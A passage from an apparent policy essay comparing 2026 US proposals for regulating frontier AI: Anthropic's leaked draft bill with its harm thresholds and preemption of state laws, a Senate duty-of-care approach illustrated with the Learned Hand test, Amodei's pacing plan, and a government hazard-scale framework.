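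The bill sets the same severity threshold as California's law and, like that law, gives no probability. It also adds the word "imminent", which makes the omission more serious. A model with a 2% chance a year of enabling an attack that kills 5,000 people would cause 100 expected deaths a year, but a judge might reasonably decide that the attack isn't imminent because it is unlikely to happen this year. If the bill had set a limit of 0.1% a year, the model would clearly have exceeded it.

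The procedure would make the case even harder. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would not defer to the department or to the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the bill did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. If the court weighed only the harm from blocking the model, even a good estimate of the model's risk would be of little use.

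The bill would also override state laws on frontier AI, including those of California, New York and Illinois, and bar the Commerce Department from ever setting its own standards for what counts as a safe model. Only Congress could later add an acceptable level of risk. The main rival bill, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act introduced in July, would also override similar state laws, but it would set standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves under Anthropic's draft.

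A company spokesperson defended the draft, saying it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and the company would revise it. He suggested future proposals would address some of the other problems. Earlier in the year, the company had published a more general framework that supported giving governments the power to block dangerous deployments, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

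The leaked bill is better evidence of Anthropic's political aims than a vague safety framework, because it shows what the company asked lawmakers for: enforceable duties, but also limits on how far the government and the states could go. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks Anthropic is more afraid that the government will enforce rules against Anthropic than that it will be unable to enforce them against everyone. This fear had some basis, since the company had just lost an appeal over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. The limits in the bill were quite explicit, so none of this shows that Anthropic used ambiguity to avoid harsher rules.

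The reaction also illustrates why companies avoid publishing figures. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported that critics accused the bill of letting technology companies "dictate acceptable body counts". This misreads the bill, because the threshold of 50 deaths or injuries determines when the government may step in and doesn't imply that 49 are acceptable. But the critics were right that the bill would not let the government block a model that threatened to kill 40 people. If Anthropic had added an acceptable probability, the headlines might have been worse.

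### A duty of care, Amodei's plan and a hazard scale

In September, senators were considering a different approach. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), they were debating whether the commerce secretary should be able to demand proof that developers were meeting a duty of care, which means taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This duty contains no number, but lawyers can quantify it with a test that the American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947. Under this test, failing to take a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the loss multiplied by the probability that the loss occurs.

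Suppose that a safeguard costs $20 million and would help prevent an attack that causes $10 billion in damage. Under Hand's rule, a reasonable company would adopt it if it lowered the probability of the attack by more than 0.2 percentage points:

$20 million ÷ $10 billion = 0.002.

A company with no estimate of the probability would find it hard to show that it had acted reasonably, so a duty of care could encourage quantification without requiring it. However, the Ford and General Motors cases show that juries can punish a company for making this calculation.

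In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups asked Congress to go further by having the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards and by making independent audits mandatory. They didn't specify whether the standards should limit risk, capability or something else.

Two proposals in November would give the government more control than Anthropic's draft bill would. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The other is *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which has no named author.

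| Proposal | Who would decide what is too dangerous | Main figures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's October bill | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Amodei's November plan | The government, with risk assessments from developers and tests by outsiders | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one |
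| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Federal agencies, through a common hazard scale | Six months to publish the scale |

Amodei would make risk assessments mandatory, place evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. These powers would go much further than the company's draft bill from the previous month. The government would still have to decide how much risk justifies blocking training, and his outline doesn't give a probability. A fixed delay of 60 to 90 days requires no such decision, but it applies equally to a model with a 0.001% chance of causing a disaster and one with a 5% chance. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture".

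The unsigned framework starts from the complaint that AI has "no common measuring stick". It would have the standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies define hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test them against real incidents. Federal examiners based inside the companies would check whether each model's safeguards matched its hazard level. In military and intelligence work, companies that knowingly concealed serious risks could face penalties for the resulting harm.

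This resembles Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, which also borrowed its levels from biosafety, except that the government would write the levels and check compliance. A company could no longer redefine a level when that level became inconvenient. Different companies' models would also be comparable, which they aren't when each company writes its own levels.

However, the framework's other model, the Department of Energy's system for nuclear facilities, measures hazard rather than risk. It sorts facilities mainly by how much harm an uncontrolled release of their radioactive material could do, without considering how likely the release is. An AI scale built this way would rank models by the damage they could do and prescribe safeguards for each rank. To choose those safeguards, the agencies would have to judge how much different safeguards reduce the probability of a disaster and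 how much remaining risk to accept. They could publish those judgements as numbers, or leave companies and the public to infer them from the list of safeguards.
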